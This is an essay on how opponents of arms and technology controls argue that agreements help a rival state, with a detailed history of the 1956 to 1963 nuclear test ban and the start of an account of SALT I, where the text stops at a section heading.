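# The charge of helping a rival: how it has shaped domestic opposition to arms and technology controls, from the nuclear test ban to AI

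## What the charge of helping a rival is, and how agreements win approval

When a government proposes to limit a weapon or technology together with a rival state, opponents at home often reply that the limit would help the rival. Americans heard this charge during the long debate over a nuclear test ban, which ended in a treaty in 1963, and again in 2026 over proposals to slow frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments in Japan and Russia have faced it too. Presenting a proposed control mainly as a gain for an adversary, whatever its other merits, can be called rivalry framing.

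The charge that an agreement helps a rival is nearly always true in a weak sense, because governments rarely sign agreements that they expect to leave them worse off. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz (2018), in *The Ratification Premium*, a study of how American presidents get arms treaties through the Senate, point out that any deal that preserves the military balance at lower cost to each side makes both sides better off. Critics therefore need to show that the rival benefits at their own country's expense, and they commonly argue this in three ways. Another line of attack targets the agreement's supporters rather than the agreement itself.

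### The four forms

Suppose two rival countries, Arden and Borland, are negotiating a treaty that would cap each at 100 missiles of a new type, and a politician in Arden wants to block it.

The cheating charge says that the adversary will break the agreement while one's own side keeps it. An opponent might say, "We will cut up our missiles on camera while Borland hides its own in tunnels." The charge has a real basis. No authority stands above states, and so, as Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, put it, they "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises." The usual answer is verification, in which each party checks that the other complies, using inspectors, satellite photographs and instruments that detect the tremor of an underground explosion. Verification only has to catch violations big enough to matter, early enough for the other side to respond. How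 early that is depends on what a successful cheater could do in the meantime, and Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, argued that states cooperate more readily when being exploited would do them little harm.

Perfect inspection would not answer the relative-gains charge, which is that the terms favour the adversary even if both sides comply. An opponent in Arden might say, "Borland has one coast to defend and we have two, so 100 missiles each will leave Borland safe and us exposed." Different terms might settle this objection, such as a higher ceiling for Arden or a limit on another weapon in which Borland leads. Arden might also settle it by spending more on forces that the treaty does not cover. The worry is strongest when there are only two rival powers, because any shift in the balance that helps one hurts the other. Among several powers of similar weight, a country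 that refuses a deal for fear of one rival's gains may lose ground to the others that sign.

The overtaking charge says that the adversary will pull ahead while one's own side holds back: "If we stop our test flights while the talks go on, Borland's engineers will have the better missile in two years." In this example, Borland has not yet made a promise it could break, so inspectors would have nothing to inspect. The charge is easiest to make against a pause that one country takes alone, but it also fits a treaty that omits a promising line of research or an ambitious third country. Supporters of restraint can answer by bringing the rival under the same limit, by holding back only as far as their lead allows, or by keeping the laboratories ready to resume work. Whether the charge is right depends on the size of the lead, the rival's speed, and whether the rival would have slowed down as well,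 all of which are hard to establish at the time.

The loyalty charge says that a proposal's supporters are agents, dupes or tools of the adversary. An opponent might say, "The people marching for this cap take their slogans, and some of their money, from Borland's embassy." Because this is a claim about people, no ceiling or inspection scheme can answer it. Even if Borland offered to open every tunnel it has, the charge would be no weaker, and an unusually generous offer might look suspicious. Evidence about who paid or instructed the supporters can answer the charge. In practice, so can the support of someone nobody could mistake for a dupe, such as a general. The charge may well be true, because governments do fund and steer political movements abroad. If it is, that is a good reason to discount what those supporters say about the treaty, but it is not evidence about the treaty itself,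 since a foreign agent may support a treaty that is good for both countries.

Politicians seldom separate the forms of the charge, and answering one can give opponents grounds for another. Inspections can reassure a legislator who worries about cheating, but they also bring foreigners onto military bases, so an opponent can object that the treaty lets in the rival's spies.

### Controls with a rival and controls aimed at one

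The missile cap in the example is a control that Arden would agree on with its rival. An export control is a rule that forbids the sale of a technology abroad or requires a license for it, usually to deny the technology to a rival, and the rival neither signs it nor wants it. The charge of helping a rival therefore tends to hurt controls agreed with a rival and to help controls aimed at one. A politician can consistently cite it as a reason to vote against a test ban and for an export ban. In the debate over an export ban, a company that wants to go on selling has to defend its loyalty.

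The tendency has exceptions. An exporter can use the rivalry to argue against a ban aimed at the rival, on the grounds that it will push the rival to build its own industry. Some controls are also mixed. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, Washington and Moscow agreed on a rule meant largely to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons, and the Senate approved it by 83 votes to 15. A safety rule that binds only a country's own firms is neither agreed with the rival nor aimed at it. The overtaking charge applies most directly to such a rule, because the rival has accepted no limit.

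### The two tables

Controls agreed with a rival need approval both abroad and at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described this as a two-level game. A national leader negotiates with foreign counterparts and, at the same time, with legislators, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A concession that makes sense in one negotiation can be ruinous in the other, and an agreement is possible only if some set of terms would be acceptable in both. For Putnam, approval at home includes any domestic decision the agreement needs in order to work, whether or not there is a formal vote. Domestic opponents can therefore stop an agreement without formally rejecting it, since negotiators who expect rejection may give up before they have a text.

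In arms talks, domestic pressure about the rival runs in one direction, toward getting more and giving less. Putnam noted that a negotiator is unlikely to hear complaints at home that the deal cuts the opponent's weapons too deeply, whereas a trade or budget deal may offend bankers because it goes too far and unions because it does not go far enough. The pressure can be useful, because a negotiator can tell the other side that a softer text would never pass. If it grows too strong, though, no terms remain that both countries could accept. Help from the other country may also be unwelcome. Putnam expected foreign pressure to backfire more often when the public sees its source as an adversary. Borland's praise for the missile treaty would help the politician in Arden who wants to defeat it.

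### How many opponents can stop a control

The domestic rules for approving an agreement determine how many people its critics have to convince. American law offers several routes to approval, and that number differs greatly among them.

| Route | Who has to approve | Who can stop it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators voting, and the president | 34 senators, if all 100 vote |
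| Executive agreement that Congress approves by law | Both houses of Congress and the president | 41 senators who refuse to end debate, or 218 of the 435 members of the House |
| Ordinary legislation, such as an export ban | Both houses and the president | The same numbers, or a president whose veto 34 senators uphold |
| Executive agreement on the president's own authority | The president | No fixed number |
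| Political commitment | The president | No fixed number |
| Unilateral restraint | The president, or the company that holds back | No fixed number |

Ratification is a state's formal consent to a treaty, and in the United States the president can give it only after the Senate agrees. *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) says this takes two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, approval takes 67 votes and 34 can block it, so a president whose party holds 55 seats needs at least twelve votes from the other party. If only 90 vote, approval takes 60 and blocking takes 31. Jimmy Carter, whom Putnam quotes, called the arrangement "an unhappy and unique feature of our democracy."

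Opponents can also stop a treaty without voting it down. The Foreign Relations Committee can decline to act, and the treaty then stays with the committee from one Congress to the next. The United States signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in 1974, but the Senate did not vote on it until 1990, when it approved the treaty 98 to 0. On the Senate floor, a simple majority can amend the text or attach reservations. The other country has to accept any change to the text, so an amendment can have the same effect as a defeat.

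Even so, outright defeat is rare. Kreps and colleagues list fifteen major arms control agreements that the United States signed after 1945 and whose parties included the Soviet Union or Russia. The Senate approved thirteen, rejected one and never voted on another. This record overstates how easy approval is, since the list leaves out every agreement that negotiators abandoned or never attempted because they expected at least 34 senators to vote against it, enough to block a treaty.

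Most American international agreements avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that treaties require. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023) cites estimates that more than 90 percent are executive agreements, which the president concludes without that vote. Some rest on an act of Congress and some on the president's constitutional powers alone. Arms limits have usually been treaties, but Congress approved the 1972 Interim Agreement on strategic weapons, part of SALT I, through ordinary legislation. The Department of Justice has concluded that Congress can even authorise a president to substantially modify American obligations under an existing arms control treaty.

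A president cannot easily limit weapons just by signing an agreement. A provision in the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse* title bars any action under a statute from obliging the country to limit its armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", except by treaty or further legislation. When consenting to several treaties, the Senate has declared that it would consider such limits only as treaties. On a plain reading, the provision does not cover limits on a civilian technology, though an opponent could argue that the technology amounts to an armament.

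A political commitment is a promise that does not bind in international law. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, which 35 nations signed, are the standard example. Presidents claim the power to make such promises without Congress, and Congress has long disputed how far that power goes. In 2015 it passed a law that gave it a chance to review and disapprove a nuclear agreement with Iran, whether or not the agreement was binding. Unilateral restraint, in which a government or company simply stops doing something, needs no foreign partner. If Congress passes a law to make a president resume, the president can veto it, and 34 senators are then enough to sustain the veto, the same number that can defeat a treaty. But a successor can usually reverse in a day what a president did without a vote.

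### Hawks, doves and the people who vouch for a deal

A hawk is a politician known for favouring confrontation with the adversary, and a dove is one known for favouring compromise. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) defines the terms in much the same way. These reputations matter because most people who judge an arms agreement, including many senators, cannot assess its technical merits. In a Pew survey in December 2010, just before the vote on New START, 83 percent of Americans said they had heard little or nothing about the treaty. A hawk who proposes a compromise gets the benefit of the doubt because nobody suspects hawks of liking compromise for its own sake. A dove may have excellent reasons for supporting a deal and still be suspected of being willing to accept any deal.

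Doves therefore seek the endorsement of a trusted expert, usually a hawkish legislator or a military chief, whose support signals to others that a deal is safe. Kreps and colleagues judge that in the United States the backing of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, is necessary for ratification but not always sufficient. Unlike verification, an endorser can make the charge of helping a rival sound absurd.

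Endorsers know their support is valuable, and they often ask for a side payment, a concession outside the agreement, in return. In arms control this is usually more spending on forces that the treaty does not limit, partly because an endorser who accepted funding for a bridge or a tax break would look bought and would reassure nobody. Extra defence spending also partly answers the relative-gains charge. The drawback for doves is that the treaty may then reduce the country's total military effort by much less than its headline numbers imply.

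### Four questions for each case

The same questions apply to every case, from naval guns to computer chips. Who made the charge, and in which form? Did later evidence support it? How was it answered? What happened to the proposal?

The question about later evidence is the hardest to answer. When an agreement took effect, inspections, defectors and archives may eventually show whether the rival kept it. For a blocked agreement, the best evidence is what the rival did without it, which may be quite different from what it would have done under it. The fate of a proposal also needs careful interpretation, because treaties fail for other reasons, including invasions, elections and personal feuds. A defeat after a loud accusation does not prove that the accusation caused it.

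## The nuclear test ban, 1956 to 1963

In the spring of 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, held a hearing on whether the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Oppenheimer had directed the wartime laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, and in 1949 he had advised against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. The commission listed that advice among the charges against him. The hearing board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance, partly because his conduct over the hydrogen bomb had disturbed the majority. Edward Teller, a physicist who had pushed hard for the hydrogen bomb, testified against him. The *Notes for Chapter Eighteen* of *Brotherhood of the Bomb* quote a letter from that July in which Teller told Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, that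 it had been a grave mistake to imply that the "opinion of a man can make him a security risk." Teller and Strauss later became leading opponents of limits on nuclear testing.

People wanted a test ban for two reasons. It would slow the arms race, because designers needed test explosions to know whether a new weapon worked. It would also end fallout, the radioactive dust that explosions in the open air spread around the world. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific dropped fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of them died.

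### Stevenson's proposal and the Bulganin letter

Adlai Stevenson, the Democrat who had lost to Dwight Eisenhower in 1952, made testing an issue when he ran again in 1956. In April he proposed that the United States stop testing hydrogen bombs, call on other countries to follow, and resume if they did not. He returned to the idea in September, and on 15 October he devoted a national television broadcast to it. His plan required no inspectors. According to Time's *The H-Bomb Argument*, he said that if another country broke its word, the United States could test again in "not more than eight weeks."

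The Republicans replied that the Soviets might cheat on a ban and overtake the United States. Vice President Richard Nixon called the proposal "catastrophic nonsense." Eisenhower told a crowd of 20,000 at the Hollywood Bowl that the country could not stake its safety on the promises of people who "time and time again have broken their word," according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Polls Put Eisenhower Ahead*. He also argued that a test took months to prepare, and that meanwhile the Soviets "could make tremendous advances where we would be standing still."

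Then the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower in a letter dated 17 October, renewing the Soviet offer to stop testing and noting that "certain prominent public figures in the United States" wanted the same thing. Moscow published the letter before Eisenhower had a careful translation. History News Network's *Adlai Stevenson Had a Peace Proposal ... Shouldn't Democrats Today?* quotes Strauss calling it a "windfall" and suggesting that the administration could turn it to "considerable advantage." In his public reply, the *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R.* (1956), Eisenhower called it interference of a kind that would get an ambassador expelled. He did not accuse Stevenson of anything and hardly needed to, since newspaper readers could see from the exchange that the Soviet premier and the Democratic candidate agreed on ending tests.

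It is doubtful whether Moscow wanted Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, to win. The Harvard Crimson's *The Bear and the Bomb* (1956) agreed that Bulganin had timed the letter for the election but disputed the common press view that he meant to help Stevenson.

Eisenhower's advisers had recommended something close to Stevenson's plan. Steiner's *The Test Ban and the 1956 Election* uses declassified records to show that on 31 August 1956, five days before Stevenson revived his proposal, a senior State Department official urged the administration to announce a one-year halt to large tests. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles had approved a draft announcement. The official pointed out that the United States planned no tests in the Pacific for "well over a year," so the halt would not restrict any American programme. Even Strauss had conceded in July that political considerations might make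 some limit advisable.

Steiner concludes that Eisenhower would probably have announced the halt if Stevenson had not proposed one. Steiner infers this from the order of events and cites no record of Eisenhower saying so. Still, it is hard to believe that the overtaking charge, as Eisenhower put it to voters, reflected the advice he was getting. Stevenson's critics had the stronger argument on one point, the time needed to prepare a test. Time reported that a major test took about two years to prepare and involved more than 10,000 people, which made eight weeks look very optimistic.

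The polls suggest that the issue hurt Stevenson little. Time reported that the first Gallup poll of the campaign had Eisenhower ahead by 52 percent to 41, or about 56 to 44 without the undecided. He won by 57.4 to 42. The shift of about two points could also reflect the war over the Suez Canal and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, both in the last fortnight of the campaign. Sewell, in *The Political Perils of Cold War Foreign Relations*, finds that foreign policy had no appreciable effect on the result. History News Network judges that the test ban won Stevenson no substantial bloc of votes and that Bulganin's letter helped to stop his momentum. The lasting effect may have been the lesson politicians drew. McGeorge Bundy, who became Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that people remembered the episode as showing "the danger to a challenger in seeming to be soft."

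### The moratorium and the quarrel over verification

Less than two years later Eisenhower did roughly what he had attacked Stevenson for proposing. On 22 August 1958 he offered to halt American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. None of the three tested from early November 1958 until September 1961.

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House as advisers, and some of them favoured a ban. Hans Bethe, a physicist at Cornell, led a panel that reported in March 1958 that by the end of the year the United States should lead in nearly all weight classes of weapon. A ban would freeze that lead, which directly answered the charge that it would help the Soviet Union more than the United States. Supporters also used the rivalry in other ways. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of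 the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, a collection of declassified documents, quote Eisenhower saying as early as 1954 that accepting a moratorium could put the Russians "on the spot." When Moscow announced its own halt at the end of March 1958, the pressure fell on Washington instead. Dulles feared that the United States would lose its standing with Japan, West Germany and Britain if it refused to stop testing too.

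Strauss, who had just left the Atomic Energy Commission, saw the decision as a triumph for the Russians and for the Democrats. Eisenhower replied in a private meeting that the commission's position "offered no prospect except an arms race into the indefinite future." As a retired general who had won two presidential elections, Eisenhower could say this without being suspected of softness toward the Russians.

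The moratorium rested on promises, and negotiators in Geneva had to agree on how to detect cheating before they could turn it into a treaty. Explosions in the air were easy to detect because they leave radioactive debris that aircraft can collect and make sounds that instruments can pick up from far away. Underground explosions were harder to identify because they shake the earth much as small earthquakes do. In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides had estimated that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 percent of underground tests down to five kilotons, the force of 5,000 tons of TNT. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of tremors that the posts could not identify. The Soviets wanted a veto over these visits and wanted the host country to supply most of the staff at the posts.

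The technical case for a ban then seemed to weaken. Data from American underground tests in late 1958 suggested that the posts would confuse far more earthquakes with explosions than the scientists had thought. The United States presented the finding in Geneva in January 1959, and the Soviets dismissed it as a diversion. They were right to doubt it, because Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union. The analysts' work was so secret that nobody outside corrected the error for several years.

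Teller, who ran the weapons laboratory at Livermore in California, objected on different grounds. He argued that a tester could muffle an underground explosion so that distant instruments recorded a much smaller one. The method, known as decoupling, is to set off the bomb in a large cavity, where the gas pushes on the walls less violently than it would on rock packed around the device. Bethe had assumed that how a bomb was placed made no difference, and later admitted he was wrong. Livermore wanted to develop small battlefield weapons, and Teller asked for a treaty that allowed underground tests too small to detect. But Bethe told the acting secretary of state, Christian Herter, that such improvements were possible but not critical, because the country already had weapons of "every type in every yield."

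Much of the dispute was over how many site visits a year would be enough. American officials long worked with a figure of 20, based on sampling a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors picked sites at random, 20 visits would give them a one-in-five chance of catching a single secret test and about a nine-in-ten chance of catching at least one of ten. With the three visits that Moscow offered, the chance of catching at least one of ten would fall to about one in four. The earthquake error matters because with half as many unexplained tremors, ten visits would give the same odds as 20. Inspectors with good intelligence would also do better than chance.

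Herter was willing to accept an imperfect verification system because he thought the fear of exposure would deter cheating. Conservative Republicans in the Senate insisted on an ironclad one. This was the most defensible version of the charge that the Soviets would cheat, since nobody could show that the system would catch every violation. But an ironclad system required many on-site inspections, and the Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies, with some reason. Eisenhower himself had spoken of the value of getting "qualified observers" into the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev, who had replaced Bulganin as premier, later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was.

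By the spring of 1960 the negotiators had agreed on the outline of a treaty that would ban all but small underground tests and put a moratorium on those. The leaders were to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American spy plane, and the prospect of an agreement disappeared.

### The inquiries into SANE and Linus Pauling

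That same month, citizens who campaigned for a ban also faced the loyalty charge. Their best-known group was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE, which Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and adviser to Stevenson, had helped found in 1957. Its pamphlet *A Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Now* lists the cellist Pablo Casals, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the missionary doctor Albert Schweitzer as honorary sponsors.

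Thomas Dodd, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, was vice-chairman of the Senate's internal security subcommittee. Shortly before SANE held a large rally at Madison Square Garden, the subcommittee questioned the rally's chief organiser, Henry Abrams, about Communist ties. Abrams refused to answer, and Cousins dismissed him. After the rally, Dodd told the Senate that Communists had infiltrated SANE and called on its leaders to remove them. The leaders declared that Communists had no place in the group and expelled New York chapters that would not accept this. Several prominent supporters resigned in protest.

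One of them was Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who had organised a petition against testing, signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and presented it to the United Nations in 1958. The subcommittee summoned him in June 1960 and again in October. He answered questions about himself but refused to name the people who had collected signatures, because he expected reprisals against them. The senators could have sought to have him prosecuted for contempt but did not.

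Some Communists probably belonged to SANE, as they did to many peace groups, and Moscow was openly campaigning for a ban. Neither fact showed that SANE took Soviet instructions, and its leaders criticised Soviet tests as well as American ones. The group lost members in its strongest city, largely because its leaders responded to the inquiries by trying to prove their loyalty.

Dodd was open to some kinds of treaty, and in May 1963 he joined Hubert Humphrey of Minnesota, the Senate's leading test-ban supporter, in sponsoring a resolution for a limited ban. His anti-Communist record made him a useful endorser.

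### Moscow resumes testing

On 31 August 1961, during a crisis over the status of Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would test again. The first explosion came the next day. The JFK Library counts 31 Soviet tests over the next three months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, which Burr and Montford put at 50 megatons (50 million tons of TNT).

The Soviet test series was the critics' best evidence in these years. Moscow had prepared it while still negotiating in Geneva, since a series that large takes more than a few weeks to assemble. John F. Kennedy, president since January, ordered underground tests. "What choice did we have?" he asked Stevenson, who was now his ambassador to the United Nations. The first American shot, on 15 September 1961, yielded 2.6 kilotons. The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until 25 April 1962, nearly eight months after the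 Soviet Union did. Kennedy's reluctance caused part of that delay, but it suggests that Stevenson's estimate of eight weeks had been much too short.

The episode proved less than critics often claimed. They had warned that Moscow would test secretly during the moratorium, and that it would prepare in secret and then race ahead. Kennedy's military advisers believed the first warning and pressed him to resume testing for that reason, but the list of tests that Russia published in the 1990s contains none between early November 1958 and September 1961. The second danger was real. In December 1961 American and British experts still gave the United States an overall advantage, but they thought the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if the Americans did not test in the atmosphere. The moratorium was only a set of matching declarations, so nothing obliged either side to give notice or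 to keep its laboratories idle.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

A ban that covered only the air, the oceans and space would not need inspectors. Eisenhower had offered one in 1959, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered another in September 1961. Khrushchev rejected both and insisted on a complete ban. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed both a complete treaty and a limited one, and he rejected those too.

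Kennedy preferred a complete ban, mainly because he thought it would discourage other countries from building nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about inspections. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had brought them close to war, Khrushchev accepted inspection visits in principle and offered two or three a year. The United States officially demanded eight to ten. Kennedy had authorised his negotiator to settle for five, but Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add "a single one."

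The Joint Chiefs of Staff were the other obstacle. In April 1963 they argued that the United States could keep its superiority only by testing "in all environments." Senior officials feared that publishing a draft of a complete ban would provoke a "head-on collision" with the Chiefs before Congress. Classified figures on the two arsenals would have been the best answer to the Chiefs because they showed the American lead, but Kennedy's advisers were not willing to declassify them. Frank Church, a Democratic senator from Idaho who wanted a treaty, told students that spring that the Senate would probably not ratify one if Kennedy submitted it that year, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *Church Fears Senate Will Reject Agreement*.

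Kennedy broke the deadlock with a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963. He asked Americans to rethink their attitude to peace and to the Soviet Union, announced new talks in Moscow, and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as others did not. Khrushchev called it the best speech by any president since Roosevelt, and the Soviet government broadcast a full translation. On 2 July Khrushchev accepted the kind of limited ban he had been refusing.

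The American envoy, Averell Harriman, still raised a complete ban when he reached Moscow, along with safeguards against spying. Khrushchev replied that this was like a cat promising to eat only the mice and leave the bacon alone. The negotiators finished the limited treaty in about ten days. Because it left out underground tests, it needed no inspectors, and this removed the main ground for the charge that Moscow would cheat. A year earlier Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had made the same argument to Kennedy, saying that with underground tests allowed, the United States could go on developing weapons without worrying about Soviet cheating.

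The treaty also had to allow for countries outside it, since France had already tested and China was close to its first bomb. It therefore let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" endangered its supreme interests. The White House considered such a clause essential for winning Senate approval.

### The Senate debate

Kennedy needed the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in June that about thirty senators were undecided and waiting to hear from their voters. It told its members to write, telephone, speak on local radio and ask ministers to preach on the subject. Cousins helped organise a citizens' committee under James Wadsworth, who had negotiated on the test ban for Eisenhower, and The Texas Observer (1963) reported that Will Clayton, a Houston businessman, had joined a presidential committee to promote the treaty. Opponents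 could not easily present such supporters as dupes.

Polls showed more support for the treaty than letters to Congress did. On 8 July, before the talks opened, Harris (1963), in *Test-Ban Pact Has Cautious Support Of 73% of Americans, Poll Shows*, found that more than seven in ten Americans backed an agreement with some caution. Two years earlier, according to the JFK Library, Gallup had found the public two to one in favour of testing, but a person can favour a treaty and still want to test while there is none. The Federation of American Scientists' *Poll Shows Support for Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Remains Strong*, written in the 1990s, counted ten polls since 1957 and found support between 61 and 85 percent in all but one. Letters to Congress reportedly ran about fifteen to one against the treaty in early August 1963. People who write to senators feel more strongly than people who answer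 pollsters, and the campaign's main task was to get the satisfied majority to write too, rather than to convert the public.

In the hearings, Frank Lausche, an Ohio Democrat, raised the cheating charge with Secretary of State Dean Rusk by listing promises the Soviets had broken. The list ran from the 1939 attack on Poland, seven years after Moscow had signed a non-aggression agreement, to the Cuban inspections that Khrushchev accepted in 1962 but which never took place. If the past was a guide, Lausche asked, "what can we expect?" (Congressional Record, 1963).

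Rusk did not dispute the history. He argued that the Soviets had no reason to sign unless they currently meant to comply, because others would probably detect a violation and because the treaty had already hurt them badly in their quarrel with China. He added that the Senate should ask whether American interests would be safe even if Moscow cheated, and said he thought they would be. This was a stronger answer than any defence of Soviet honesty. Lausche still voted no, but by then his stated reason was the relative-gains charge, that the treaty put the United States at a military disadvantage and gave Russia "positions of favor to which it is not entitled."

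Teller testified to the senators in August that ratification would give away the country's future safety, chiefly because Americans needed atmospheric explosions to learn how to defend against incoming missiles. Air Force scientists also feared that Soviet researchers had learned more from the 1961 tests about the pulse a nuclear explosion releases, which can damage electronics. Rusk had complained in June that Teller was not "talking as a technical man" on the subject. On the other side, according to a Senate speech preserved in the CIA's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) file, all but one of the witnesses before the Foreign Relations Committee thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons.

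The most alarming version of the charge that the treaty would help the Soviet Union more than the United States came from Chester Ward, a retired admiral. Senator Strom Thurmond of South Carolina placed Ward's article in the record on 19 September. Ward started from the Joint Chiefs' own statement that the Soviet Union led in the design of weapons of tens of megatons and that the United States could not catch up under the treaty. He then credited the United States with 500 long-range missiles of 3 megatons each, or 1,500 megatons, and the Soviet Union with 120 missiles of 30 megatons each, or 3,600 megatons. From these figures he predicted a Soviet surprise attack or ultimatum.

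Ward's argument fails by a rule that he cited. Doubling a bomb's yield does not double the area it destroys, because much of the extra force falls on what is already rubble. The area grows with the two-thirds power of the yield. By that measure the American missiles equal 500 × 3^(2/3), or about 1,040 one-megaton bombs, and the Soviet ones equal 120 × 30^(2/3), or about 1,160. A Soviet advantage of 140 percent in total yield shrinks to about 11 percent. When Ward projected the gap to 1966, he multiplied it by two-thirds instead of raising the yields to the two-thirds power. His figure for Soviet warheads was also several times too high by later estimates. He left out American bombers because he assumed McNamara would soon scrap them all, but the B-52 is still in service.

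Ward was also selective with the Chiefs' paper. He quoted its statement that the United States was "clearly ahead" in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war, then explained it away. The Chiefs had listed the treaty's drawbacks, including a "euphoria" that might make the West less vigilant, but decided on 12 August that its advantages outweighed them, provided that the government accepted four safeguards. These were an aggressive programme of underground tests, well-funded weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better means of monitoring other countries.

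Kennedy agreed. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide who had been in Moscow with Harriman, later said that the Chiefs had demanded a "high price." The safeguards also addressed the charge that the Soviets would overtake the United States, which was hard to dismiss after Moscow resumed testing without warning in 1961. If it did so again, American test sites and crews would be ready. The government kept them ready until 1993, at a cost of $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

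Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, had been sceptical. On 9 September, as the debate opened, Kennedy met Senate leaders and agreed to reassure Congress that the treaty would not halt American atomic development, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Senate Begins Debate*. Kennedy put the assurances in a letter. Dirksen read it to the Senate and announced his support, saying he would not want his tombstone to record that he knew what had happened at Hiroshima and did not take a first step.

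The loyalty charge was much weaker in this debate than it had been in 1960. On 19 September the Democratic leader, Mike Mansfield, complained that columnists and organisations were questioning the motives of senators who opposed the treaty as well as those who supported it, and asked them to stop. Opponents still argued that the treaty would mislead the public, and one told The Texas Observer that it was "a cruel deception" about Soviet intentions.

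On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19, leaving the opponents 15 short of the 34 they needed to block it. Eleven of the 19 were Democrats, most of them from the South, and 25 of the 33 Republicans voted in favour. Barry Goldwater was one of the Republicans who voted no. When he ran for president the next year, Democrats ran advertisements telling parents that he had opposed the treaty that kept fallout out of their children's food.

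### What later evidence showed

The test ban's supporters were right about fallout. In 1956 the administration's defenders had said it exposed people to a small fraction of the dose from routine X-rays. A government study completed in 2001 estimated that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States, though scientists still debate the effect of low doses. After the treaty, neither superpower tested in the atmosphere again, but France did so until 1974 and China until 1980. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material across borders, which the treaty forbade.

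The feared Soviet advantage in very large bombs also turned out to matter little. Ward had written that missiles were already so accurate that they could improve little, though by his own account a 20 percent gain in accuracy was worth as much as doubling the yield against a protected target. Missiles of that time landed within about half a mile of their targets. By the 1980s the best American ones landed within a few hundred feet, so their designers had no use for a 50-megaton warhead. Teller's fear for missile defence also proved exaggerated. In 1971 the United States carried out an underground test in Alaska of a warhead of about five megatons for a defensive missile.

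The critics of a complete ban had a better case than its supporters admitted at the time. A 1966 experiment in a Mississippi salt dome confirmed that decoupling, or setting off a bomb in a large cavity to muffle it, could cut the signal from a small explosion roughly seventyfold. Hiding a larger bomb would require digging an enormous cavity unnoticed, so the method is most useful for tests of little military value. Monitoring also improved until it could detect explosions above one kiloton with high probability. But on the evidence available in 1963, a senator could reasonably doubt that three on-site inspections a year would be enough.

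Kennedy hoped the treaty would keep other countries from getting the bomb, but it mostly did not. China exploded its first on 16 October 1964, and his own arms control agency had advised him that a test ban would not be a significant obstacle. He had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The number stayed far lower, but mostly because of later agreements and alliances.

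The treaty did least for those who had wanted it to slow the arms race. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, write that it merely drove testing underground, and that Kennedy accepted this to win the Chiefs' support. The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests in all, about two-thirds of them after the treaty, and averaged more than 40 a year for the rest of the 1960s. A later essay in The New York Review of Books called the agreement the outstanding example of a "theater of delusion." Once the fallout stopped, much of the pressure for a complete ban disappeared, whereas the Chiefs had worried that relief would weaken public support for the weapons programme. American underground tests continued until 1992, and in 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty that would have ended them permanently.

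## SALT I and SALT II, 1972 to 1980

The 1963 treaty did not limit missiles, and both superpowers kept building them. The two countries began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. Within a year, each had more than a thousand land-based missiles that could reach the other's territory.

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow in May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country only a token defence against incoming missiles, so that neither would need to build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers (land silos and submarine launch tubes) for five years.

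The freeze kept the two forces at different sizes. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union 1,618. With submarine tubes included, the United States started with 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union with 2,358. Each side could add tubes only by scrapping older launchers, so the gap would last as long as the agreement did.

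The United States led in the weapons the agreement left out, which *SALT Treaties* lists as bombers, nuclear forces based near Soviet territory, and missile warheads. American engineers had already begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could each fly to a separate target, an arrangement known as MIRV, so one American launcher could hit as many targets as several Soviet ones.

Whether these terms favoured Moscow depended on what the ceilings were compared with. According to an account published by the National Institute for Public Policy (2022), supporters compared them with what the Soviets would probably have built in five years without them, a test by which the United States gained, while critics compared the two sides' ceilings with each other.

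### The price of SALT I

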